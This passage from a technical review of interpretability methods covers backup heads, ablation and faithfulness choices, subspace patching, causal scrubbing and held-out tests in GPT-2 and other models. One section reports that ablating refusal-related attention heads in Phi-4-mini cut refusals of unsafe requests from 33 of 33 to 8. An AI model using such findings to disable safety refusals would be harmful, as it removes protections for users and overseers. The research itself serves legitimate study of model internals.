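Here, own is what the unit contributes when the core neurons are neutral, and γ is its response to their signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those values were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

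The evidence that these units respond gradually is good, though it comes mostly from one task and from units that Ahmad and colleagues picked for writing words about truth or falsity. It is also compatible with backups in the ordinary sense. A linear counterweight could hide the loss of a head completely only if it had also cancelled that head completely in the intact model, so if the behaviour survives almost unchanged, something else must supply the answer. In the equation, that source could be a unit with a positive own term. With own = 1 and γ = −1.5, the unit contributes −0.5 in the clean run and +1 once the core is neutral, so it changes from opposing the answer to supporting it.

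*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also provides evidence against a single simple mechanism of compensation. It removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. With each removal, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying suppressed it less, until almost no suppression remained. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut their direct signal to selected later heads. Suppression again weakened, but the backup heads barely responded or contributed slightly less. The backup heads therefore react to something that reaches them by other routes. An experiment that cut only the direct path would have missed their compensation for removed retrieval heads.

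A fully dormant backup is also invisible to an ordinary search. In the intact model, removing it has no effect, which is equally true of an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's own activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method ablates each candidate u twice, before and after removing the known set S, and scores the growth in its effect:

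score(u) = effect of removing u after S has gone − effect of removing u with S present

With the three name movers as S, Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. They also tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, but removing those sets identified the backup heads no better than chance. When they removed the name movers and froze the heads selected by their method at the values those heads had in the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply, so the selected heads carry out the repair.

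### Interaction effects between components

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put numbers on the difference between restoring and removing a component. They use terms from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change from restoring a component in the corrupted run. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change from removing it from the clean run. The two differ by an interaction term:

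NIE = PIE + INT

INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The effect of removing several components together also includes cross-interactions. For two components, the cross-interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Both INT and the cross-interaction change sign between the OR and AND examples.

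| | Restore A (PIE) | Remove A (NIE) | INT | Remove A and B separately, summed | Remove both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| y = min(A, B) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 closely resembles the first row. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th among the heads. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives an interaction of −2.281. A researcher could report either effect as the importance of head 9.9, although one is almost nine times the other.

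The previous token, duplicate token and induction heads showed the reverse pattern. Restoring any one of them had almost no effect, because it can help only if the later heads are also working. All nine still ranked in the top 26 by the effect of removing them. Every pairing of one of these heads with an S-inhibition head had a negative cross-interaction, as the AND example predicts.

Interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly, and it tends to grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rankings of heads by restoration and by removal correlated at 0.996. For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Very similar prompts make the two experiments agree but can also hide components.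 For example, with a corrupted prompt that only swapped the names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also examined a benchmark for circuit-discovery methods, made up of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was effectively zero, so a method can do well on much of the benchmark without handling redundancy.

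Three of the eight heads labelled as backups turned out not to depend on the name movers, since they had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. But the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, a reversal that Ahmad and colleagues' equation allows. No single-head score could have identified these cases. Even the sign of INT is ambiguous, since the negative name movers and the induction heads both have a positive INT, but the negative name movers work against the right answer.

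The paper also reports the effect of removing the whole circuit, which Wang and colleagues did not plot. Ablating all 26 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs lowered the logit difference by 4.75. GPT-2 small's usual logit difference is about 3.56, so the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The whole circuit is therefore necessary on prompts from these templates, even though its best-known heads are almost dispensable as a group.

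Ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by only 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so without the circuit they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Much of the 4.75 drop therefore comes from what the remaining heads do in a damaged model, and its size is a poor measure of how much the circuit normally contributes.

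### Three recent tests of necessity

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) report a strong necessity result in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They gave four models pairs of sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should continue with a thing or event. They ranked edges by EAP-IG on 500 pairs and ran ablations on about 4,000 other pairs. A faithfulness of 1 means that the ablation left the model's preference unchanged, and 0 means that the model responds to the first sentence as it does to the second.

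Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. Punzo and colleagues also ablated other groups of 20 edges from the top 200, including 100 random groups in each model, and the most damaging of these left faithfulness at 0.58. Random groups of 20 from the whole graph did far less damage than the top edges too. These comparisons rule out the possibility that removing any 20 fairly important edges would have the same effect.

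Punzo and colleagues then deleted either the top 20 edges or the whole circuit and searched the remaining graph for a backup. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.056 with the top 20 edges deleted and 0.0004 with the whole circuit deleted. This search adds little to the ablation result, because the rest of the model was already running during the ablation, so any effective backup could have taken over then. They acknowledge that the search might have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or that a different objective would reveal.

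The result is less specific to animacy than it looks. The two sentences differ only in the verb, so all the information that distinguishes them enters the network at that word, and the edge from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-ranked. Removing an edge so close to the input could disrupt anything that depends on the verb. The control groups have the same number of edges, but they are not matched for position. Ablating the same 20 edges on another task that depends on the verb would help to show whether the effect is specific to animacy or a general disruption of verb processing.

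The test sentences also share a template with the search sentences. When both the sentence form and the answer type changed, the isolated circuits were 5–52% accurate, compared with 84–94% for the full models. The circuits were therefore not sufficient for the new sentences, which suggests that the necessity result may not extend far beyond the original template either.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made thorough testing easier by changing the model. The method repeatedly removes weak edges and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the remaining edges. Across four behaviours and eight models, the final circuits had 3 to 1,976 edges. The table gives the adapted model's median accuracy after removing a circuit and after removing the same number of random edges.

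| Behaviour | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated text | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On IOI, 0.50 is chance, so the model lost nearly all ability to choose the right name. Random removal did almost no harm for three of the behaviours, so these results are good demonstrations of joint necessity in the adapted models. They may not hold for the original models, because training that moves a behaviour into fewer edges may also remove backups. On IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit kept all three name movers but only five of the eight backups.

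The smaller circuits also allowed tests that are usually infeasible. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges in 19 circuits with up to 13 edges each, and found that 11 of the circuits had no superfluous edges. In another experiment covering 48 runs, he compared the effect of removing both edges in a pair with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. These differed for at least one pair in every circuit, even those with only three edges, so interactions between edges are not limited to large, untidy circuits.

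The third case shows that later components of a model can clearly depend on an earlier one even when removing the earlier one barely changes the model's behaviour. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied how three models refuse requests. In each model, one middle-layer attention head, called the gate, appeared to trigger later heads that strengthen the signal to refuse. Knocking out the gate reduced the direct contribution of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

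Frank then had people judge Phi-4-mini's responses to unsafe requests under several ablations, without knowing which response came from which condition.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

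Later heads depend on the gate, but refusals hardly depend on it, much as the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder. With 33 responses per condition, however, the data are consistent with ablating the gate reducing refusals by up to about 15 percentage points. Ablating heads across several layers had a much larger effect, which is consistent with redundancy between layers. The number of heads cannot fully explain this, since ablating the group of 26 had a smaller effect than ablating the group of ten. But the experiment did not ablate a random group of ten heads from the same layers for comparison, so it does not show how much of the drop is specific to the chosen heads.

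### When necessity is too strict a demand

Redundancy makes necessity the wrong standard for individual components. In the OR example, neither route is necessary, yet together they produce the entire output, so it would be odd to say that neither contributes. Senthil Kumar removed the edges of each circuit one at a time and counted those whose loss lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. The median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task, even though removing whole circuits did great damage. Requiring each component to be necessary would therefore reject most parts of circuits that clearly matter.

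Researchers can still test whether a whole circuit is necessary. If the behaviour survives ablating the circuit, they can look for backups and ablate both together. If the two sets are redundant, the behaviour should survive the loss of either one but fail without both. If it survives the loss of both, the account is still incomplete. Either way, the researchers have to revise the original claim, because the circuit is not the only route to the behaviour. They can look for backups without trying every combination of components. Gong and colleagues' method tests each remaining component once before and once after removing the circuit. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete IOI circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so a substantial part of the mechanism was still missing.

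Joint ablation will eventually make any behaviour fail if researchers keep adding components to the ablated set, because a model with enough missing parts cannot do anything. Researchers should therefore use the discovery set to choose the list of backup components before running the final test. A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects does not prove redundancy, since a model may tolerate two disturbances separately but fail when they are combined.

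Large ablations can cause general damage well before the model stops working. In Senthil Kumar's agreement task, removing random edges lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, so only 40 of the 52 points lost when the circuit was removed are specific to it. In GPT-2, the median agreement circuit contained 453 of the graph's 2,041 edges, and losing more than a fifth of their connections would affect most models. A joint ablation therefore needs a control ablation of the same size, with a similar spread across layers, and a check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. The results can also depend on the replacement values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

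## How the choice of ablation and metric changes the result

An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, which can itself cause harm. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of what the component had computed about the prompt, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value. That value may make later components process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may produce a combination of activations that never occurred during training. Only the effect of deletion is evidence that the model needed the component's information.

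### What each ablation inserts

Suppose one component sends two signals at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The signal n, which indicates that a name comes next, is 10 on every IOI sentence. The signal w is 2 if the right answer is the first name in the sentence and −2 if it is the second. The logit of "Mary" is n + w and the logit of "John" is n − w. The only other candidate is "the", with a fixed logit of 5.

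| Replacement | n | w | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Value from a sentence where the second name is right | 10 | −2 | −4 | 1.8% |

Zero ablation removes both n, the signal that the next word is a name, and w, the signal for which name, so the model outputs "the". Mean ablation over a balanced set of IOI sentences keeps n, which is the same in every sentence, but averages w to zero. The model still predicts a name, but has no signal for which one. Resample ablation copies the value from another prompt. This also keeps n, but here it replaces w with a signal for the wrong name, and the model outputs "John" with high probability.

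The right ablation depends on the question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to pick the right name. A researcher who uses mean ablation must also state which prompts went into the mean. A mean over ordinary web text would remove most of n, because few words in such text are followed by a name.

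The metric matters too. Zero and mean ablation give the same logit difference in the table, but very different probabilities for "Mary".

Each of these replacements can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0 even if that output is always near 10. Mean ablation sets w to 0, although w is always 2 or −2. Resampling uses a value that did occur on some prompt, but perhaps never alongside the model's other activations on this prompt.

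Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output of component A with the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M with A set to a, M) ]

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from those of the full model M, and E averages over prompts. Since a* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular one. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss, because a randomly drawn value does no better on average than the best constant.

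"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. The paper attributes the rest of the loss to spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components misleading information. If this is right, the usual methods can make a component look several times more necessary than it is.

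Optimal ablation is a demanding test of necessity because it uses the constants that best preserve the behaviour. For the same reason, it is a lenient test of sufficiency, where the constants replace everything outside the circuit. It doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every available constant may still mislead the model a little. In principle, the optimiser could also find a constant that activates a backup route. Researchers have to fit the constants on the discovery set, because a test on prompts used to fit them would no longer be held out.

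### How far faithfulness scores move

An early systematic study by Miller and colleagues showed how much these details matter. They reviewed seven previous studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They describe an ablation experiment in terms of six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, heads, neurons or features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, one edge or one full path |
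| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, at particular token positions. But their circuit is a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside it, still at particular token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Depending on how these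 choices were combined, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, where it favours the wrong name.

The order of averaging and dividing also changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. Even without those outliers, the scores varied so much that the average was good while the circuit matched the model poorly on many prompts.

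They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and its edges scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The other, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. With resampling it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The isolated circuit also scored 0% with resampling, but the signal from outside the circuit may have outweighed any information it had about the right sport.

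The replacement value can even determine which circuit counts as correct. Conmy and colleagues' search performed poorly with corrupted prompts on two small compiled transformers, whose algorithms are known exactly. One of them computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. An edge from the input to its attention head carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge looks essential, but patching from another prompt replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched with corrupted prompts. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted prompts for both the definition and the search, and worked with edges throughout, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuits perfectly.

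Later work with finer units also reports extreme scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one feature circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding more features brought faithfulness closer to 1, but not steadily, so a researcher could choose a threshold that gives a misleadingly good score.

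Most of Miller and colleagues' comparisons ablate what is outside the circuit. These show that sufficiency scores are fragile, but we can infer little from them about how much a necessity result would change under the same changes in method. When Miller and colleagues ablated the sports circuit itself, performance collapsed with both mean ablation and resampling.

### Explanation multiplicity

Each of those comparisons changes one or two settings of a test on a fixed circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven settings together, including those of the circuit search. The motivation was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is of little use if another competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

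The study used IOI in GPT-2 small. It varied the search objective, the ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts, with every option taken from published code. Mahale registered the analysis in advance. One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model most of it lies and how many components it involves, such as "early layers, distributed".

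Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered only 41.1% of the circuits, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5%. The table shows how often analysts disagree when they all share one setting.

| Setting held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
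| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The two leading statements, which Mahale regards as contradictory, may be compatible. A search that keeps ten edges could return mostly late heads, and one that keeps thousands could return the same heads plus many early components, so both circuits could belong to one mechanism. Comparing only circuits of equal size and leaving size out of the statement is fairer, and it lowers the disagreement to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real about where the computation happens, but over a quarter of pairs still disagree about it.

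The circuits also behaved differently, with almost no agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Makou and colleagues had found the opposite with Pythia, where circuits with different edges worked on one another's prompts, but they used one method throughout and changed only the wording. Circuits seem much less interchangeable when the method changes too.

These percentages depend on the mix of options in the study. The threshold rule discarded 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency as the metric, but under 1% of those that used comprehensiveness. More than half of the circuits ended up coming from combinations that used comprehensiveness. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

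### A real effect with the wrong explanation

Researchers sometimes patch only part of an activation, usually a single direction v that they think encodes a concept. If h is the activation on the current prompt and h′ is its value on another prompt, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where v has length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted by opening a route that the model does not normally use.

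Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected, because the output doesn't use it. h₂ is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
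|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, h₁ differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference over both h₁ and h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has in normal use, and the output becomes 5. The change in output is as large as if the researcher had found h₃, but the network used neither h₁ nor h₂ to compute its answer.

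Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes little to IOI. They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the two names, then patched in its value from a sentence with the names reversed. This reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's hidden activations have no effect on its output, so many directions are disconnected from the output. When they removed the disconnected part of their direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

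*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats these effects as facts about how networks represent information. It also argues that the check can reject a good explanation. In the toy network, the part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the check too.

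That calculation uses the readable part at its original length. Scaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the mixture of h₁ and h₂. Either way, the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy example depend on the choice of coordinates, but argue that the real case is different because the equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix separate parts of the model.

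The two groups also disagree about whether the effect is large. The patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 output the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so moving nearly half the logit difference is substantial for one component. Either way, the effect is poor evidence of necessity, because replacing the layer's whole activation did not weaken the behaviour.

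*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. In the IOI case, the rest of the MLP activation must therefore push the logit difference back by about 55 percentage points. They attribute most such excesses to training, because a common objective keeps improving as a direction's effect grows. On movie reviews in a small Qwen model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training towards the input's actual effect instead removed most of the excess just before the output.

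They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. This comparison would flag the MLP direction but not the toy one, where the misleading direction and the whole activation both change the output by 4.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation can show that a list of components matters even if the researcher is wrong about what they do. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the description as well as the list. It works as follows:

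1. State which components matter and what information each one represents.
2. Give every path through the model its own copy of the input, so that paths can receive different prompts.
3. Replace each circuit component's activation with its value from a random prompt that agrees on the information the component supposedly represents.
4. Replace everything outside the circuit with values from random prompts.
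5. Measure how much of the original performance survives.

For IOI, a researcher might claim that the S-inhibition heads represent only the position of the repeated name. If so, their output on the Mary and John sentence should be interchangeable with their output on a sentence about Alice and Bob in the same arrangement. When Wang and colleagues made a swap of this kind, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Position therefore explains most of what these heads contribute, but they also represent something else. Ordinary ablation of the heads outside the circuit could not have revealed this, because the S-inhibition heads would still compute their normal values.

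Scrubbing is also a stricter test than mean ablation of the components outside the circuit. Suppose the circuit supplies a logit difference of 1 in favour of the correct answer, and two outside components supply z and −z, where z is 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest. The two cancel on every prompt. Mean ablation sets both to 0, and the model is still always right. If scrubbing draws the two values from separate random prompts, they add up to −4 a quarter of the time, and accuracy falls to 75%. The claim that neither component matters is false, because the model relies on the two cancelling.

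The full procedure is often impractical because a large model has so many paths. Passing it also would not show that a circuit is necessary. Scrubbing randomises everything outside the circuit, including any backup route, so a circuit can pass even if the otherwise intact model would produce the same behaviour without it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used scrubbing as a standard but did not fully meet it. They trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its mean over the training text. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 units and 9 connections.

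They report that their circuits only sometimes pass the test of interchangeable values. In one check, they restricted each unit to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, replacing the outside units with random values from the training text was also a much harder test than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unrealistic activations should usually lower a circuit's score. This is plausible, but in the cancellation example mean ablation raises the score.

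Gao and colleagues had another reason to prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name differs between pairs, so patching from one prompt to the other leaves the name intact. The search can then omit the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs that part to find the right variable. Patching made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. A mean over the training text removes the name, just as a mean over web text would remove the expectation of a name in IOI.

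They also tested necessity by ablating only the circuit, and the model's performance on the tasks dropped sharply. This partly addresses the worry about mean ablation, because ablating a circuit that only looked good in isolation might not have harmed the full model. However, they raised their sufficiency scores by rescaling and shifting each isolated circuit's final logits to improve its fit, and they are unsure whether that is justified.

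They also tested one of their circuits, which closes nested lists, without ablation. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail in this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports their account of the computation on prompts unlike the original ones, but it does not test whether the circuit is necessary there.

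### Which choices to fix and which to vary

The claim being tested determines some choices, so researchers should fix these before the held-out test. A claim about edges needs edge ablation, and a claim about particular token positions needs ablation at those positions, as Miller and colleagues recommend. A necessity claim requires ablating the circuit itself in a clean run.

Other choices have several reasonable options, so researchers need to name one main replacement value, one metric and one way of averaging it. They also need to state which prompts any mean is computed from and what result would count as failure. They should compute means and optimal constants without using held-out prompts. They should also use the discovery set to check that the intervention acts at the intended point in the model and that the metric is not already at its floor or ceiling.

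The replacement value is the most useful thing to vary afterwards. If a behaviour fails under zero ablation but survives mean ablation over the task's prompts, the behaviour may depend on something the component supplies on every prompt, or the zeros themselves may have caused the damage. If it fails under zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain the failure. Li and Subramani ran their main tests with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

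It also makes sense to report a second metric, such as accuracy alongside logit difference, and to repeat the search with another discovery method. Drawing new random samples takes less work, but fixing the sample hardly changed the disagreement in Mahale's study, so agreement between samples is weak evidence that a result would hold under the other choices. Researchers should list these variations in advance and report all of them, because choosing the best result afterwards would bring back the selection bias that the held-out set was meant to remove.

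## What held-out tests with controls have found

Six studies from 2026 tested interventions inside language models on data not used in the search and compared the results with controls. Most are preprints, so other researchers have had little time to check or repeat them. Some ablate components, and others push an activation in a chosen direction or move part of it between runs. None removes a complete circuit on the scale of the 26 IOI heads, but they show which positive results disappear under an additional control.

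### Ablating the wrong thing

Adding a control does not correct an intervention that acts in the wrong place. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang reports finding such an error while auditing an existing program for ablating attention heads. The program used a hook, a piece of code that alters an activation while the model runs.

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, so every number that leaves the block can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program set 64 numbers to zero after this step, when they no longer belonged to any one head.

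For example, suppose head A outputs 3, head B outputs 1, and the projection turns them into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Ablating A means setting its output to zero before the projection, which gives (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after the projection instead gives (0, 2), and the 2 still depends on both heads.

Huang compared the two hooks on a copying task. The model is given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057. The two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

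The faulty hook still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking, so the results alone would not reveal the mistake. Huang's code now checks before each experiment that the hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small chose the right word on 99.5% of the copying prompts. It never gave the right answer on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. So accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect on either task.

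Accuracy on the copying task is near its ceiling, and an ablation can make the right word much less likely without lowering accuracy. The right word had an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could reduce that to 29% and leave accuracy unchanged, as long as no other word became more likely than the right one.

The model's accuracy on the addition task is already 0%, so it cannot fall. This can make an ablation look specific when it isn't. If a researcher ablates a head that the model needs for every task, copying accuracy falls, addition accuracy stays at 0%, and the head appears to matter only for copying.

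Huang therefore measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both tasks. This measure is still imperfect for addition because GPT-2 small gave the right sum a probability of roughly 0.06%. A change in that figure probably reflects how readily the model produces a plausible number rather than how well it adds.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang generated 200 copying prompts and divided them equally into a discovery set and a held-out set before measuring any effects. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery set were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0.

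The two controls each used 1,000 draws of five heads. The random control drew from the whole model, to check whether any five heads would do as much damage. The layer-matched control drew the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, excluding the chosen heads. Matching layers matters because early layers feed everything that follows, so any head there might have a large effect.

| Held-out result | Chosen heads | Random heads | Layer-matched heads |
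|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in log-probability (nats) | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Interval | 0.353 to 0.474 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The interval for the chosen heads is a 95% confidence interval, and the intervals for the two controls cover the middle 90% of draws. No draw from either control matched the chosen heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so selection noise cannot explain the result.

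That stability also makes the comparison with the controls less impressive, because if the ranking barely changes, the top five heads on the discovery set will almost certainly beat other heads on the held-out set. The controls establish that the effect is unusually large, but not what the heads do. None of the five is among the induction heads in the IOI circuit, although induction heads are known for copying repeated text.

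The 0.412 is also an average over heads ablated one at a time. Huang did not ablate the five together, so the study does not test whether the group is necessary for copying.

To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating them on addition from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablation also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

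In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the chosen heads again affected copying more than either control did. But the gap between their effect on copying and their effect on addition shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but there is no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for other tasks.

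The result differed in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers. The five chosen heads had an effect on copying of 0.586 nats. Their excess over addition was 0.492, which none of the 1,000 random sets matched. The same procedure can therefore support a specific claim in one model and reject it in another.

All the prompts followed one template, so the held-out set contained new words in the same kind of sentence. Huang also used only one split of the data and one control task. The only ablation method was zero ablation, so inserting zeros may itself have caused some of the damage.

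### Sign errors in mathematics

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied single-token sign errors, in which a model works through a long calculation correctly except that it writes a minus where it needs a plus, or the reverse. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign.

They tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, computing determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrating by parts. The discovery set had 1,000 solutions and the held-out set had 2,253, and both sets included correct and incorrect solutions. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit.

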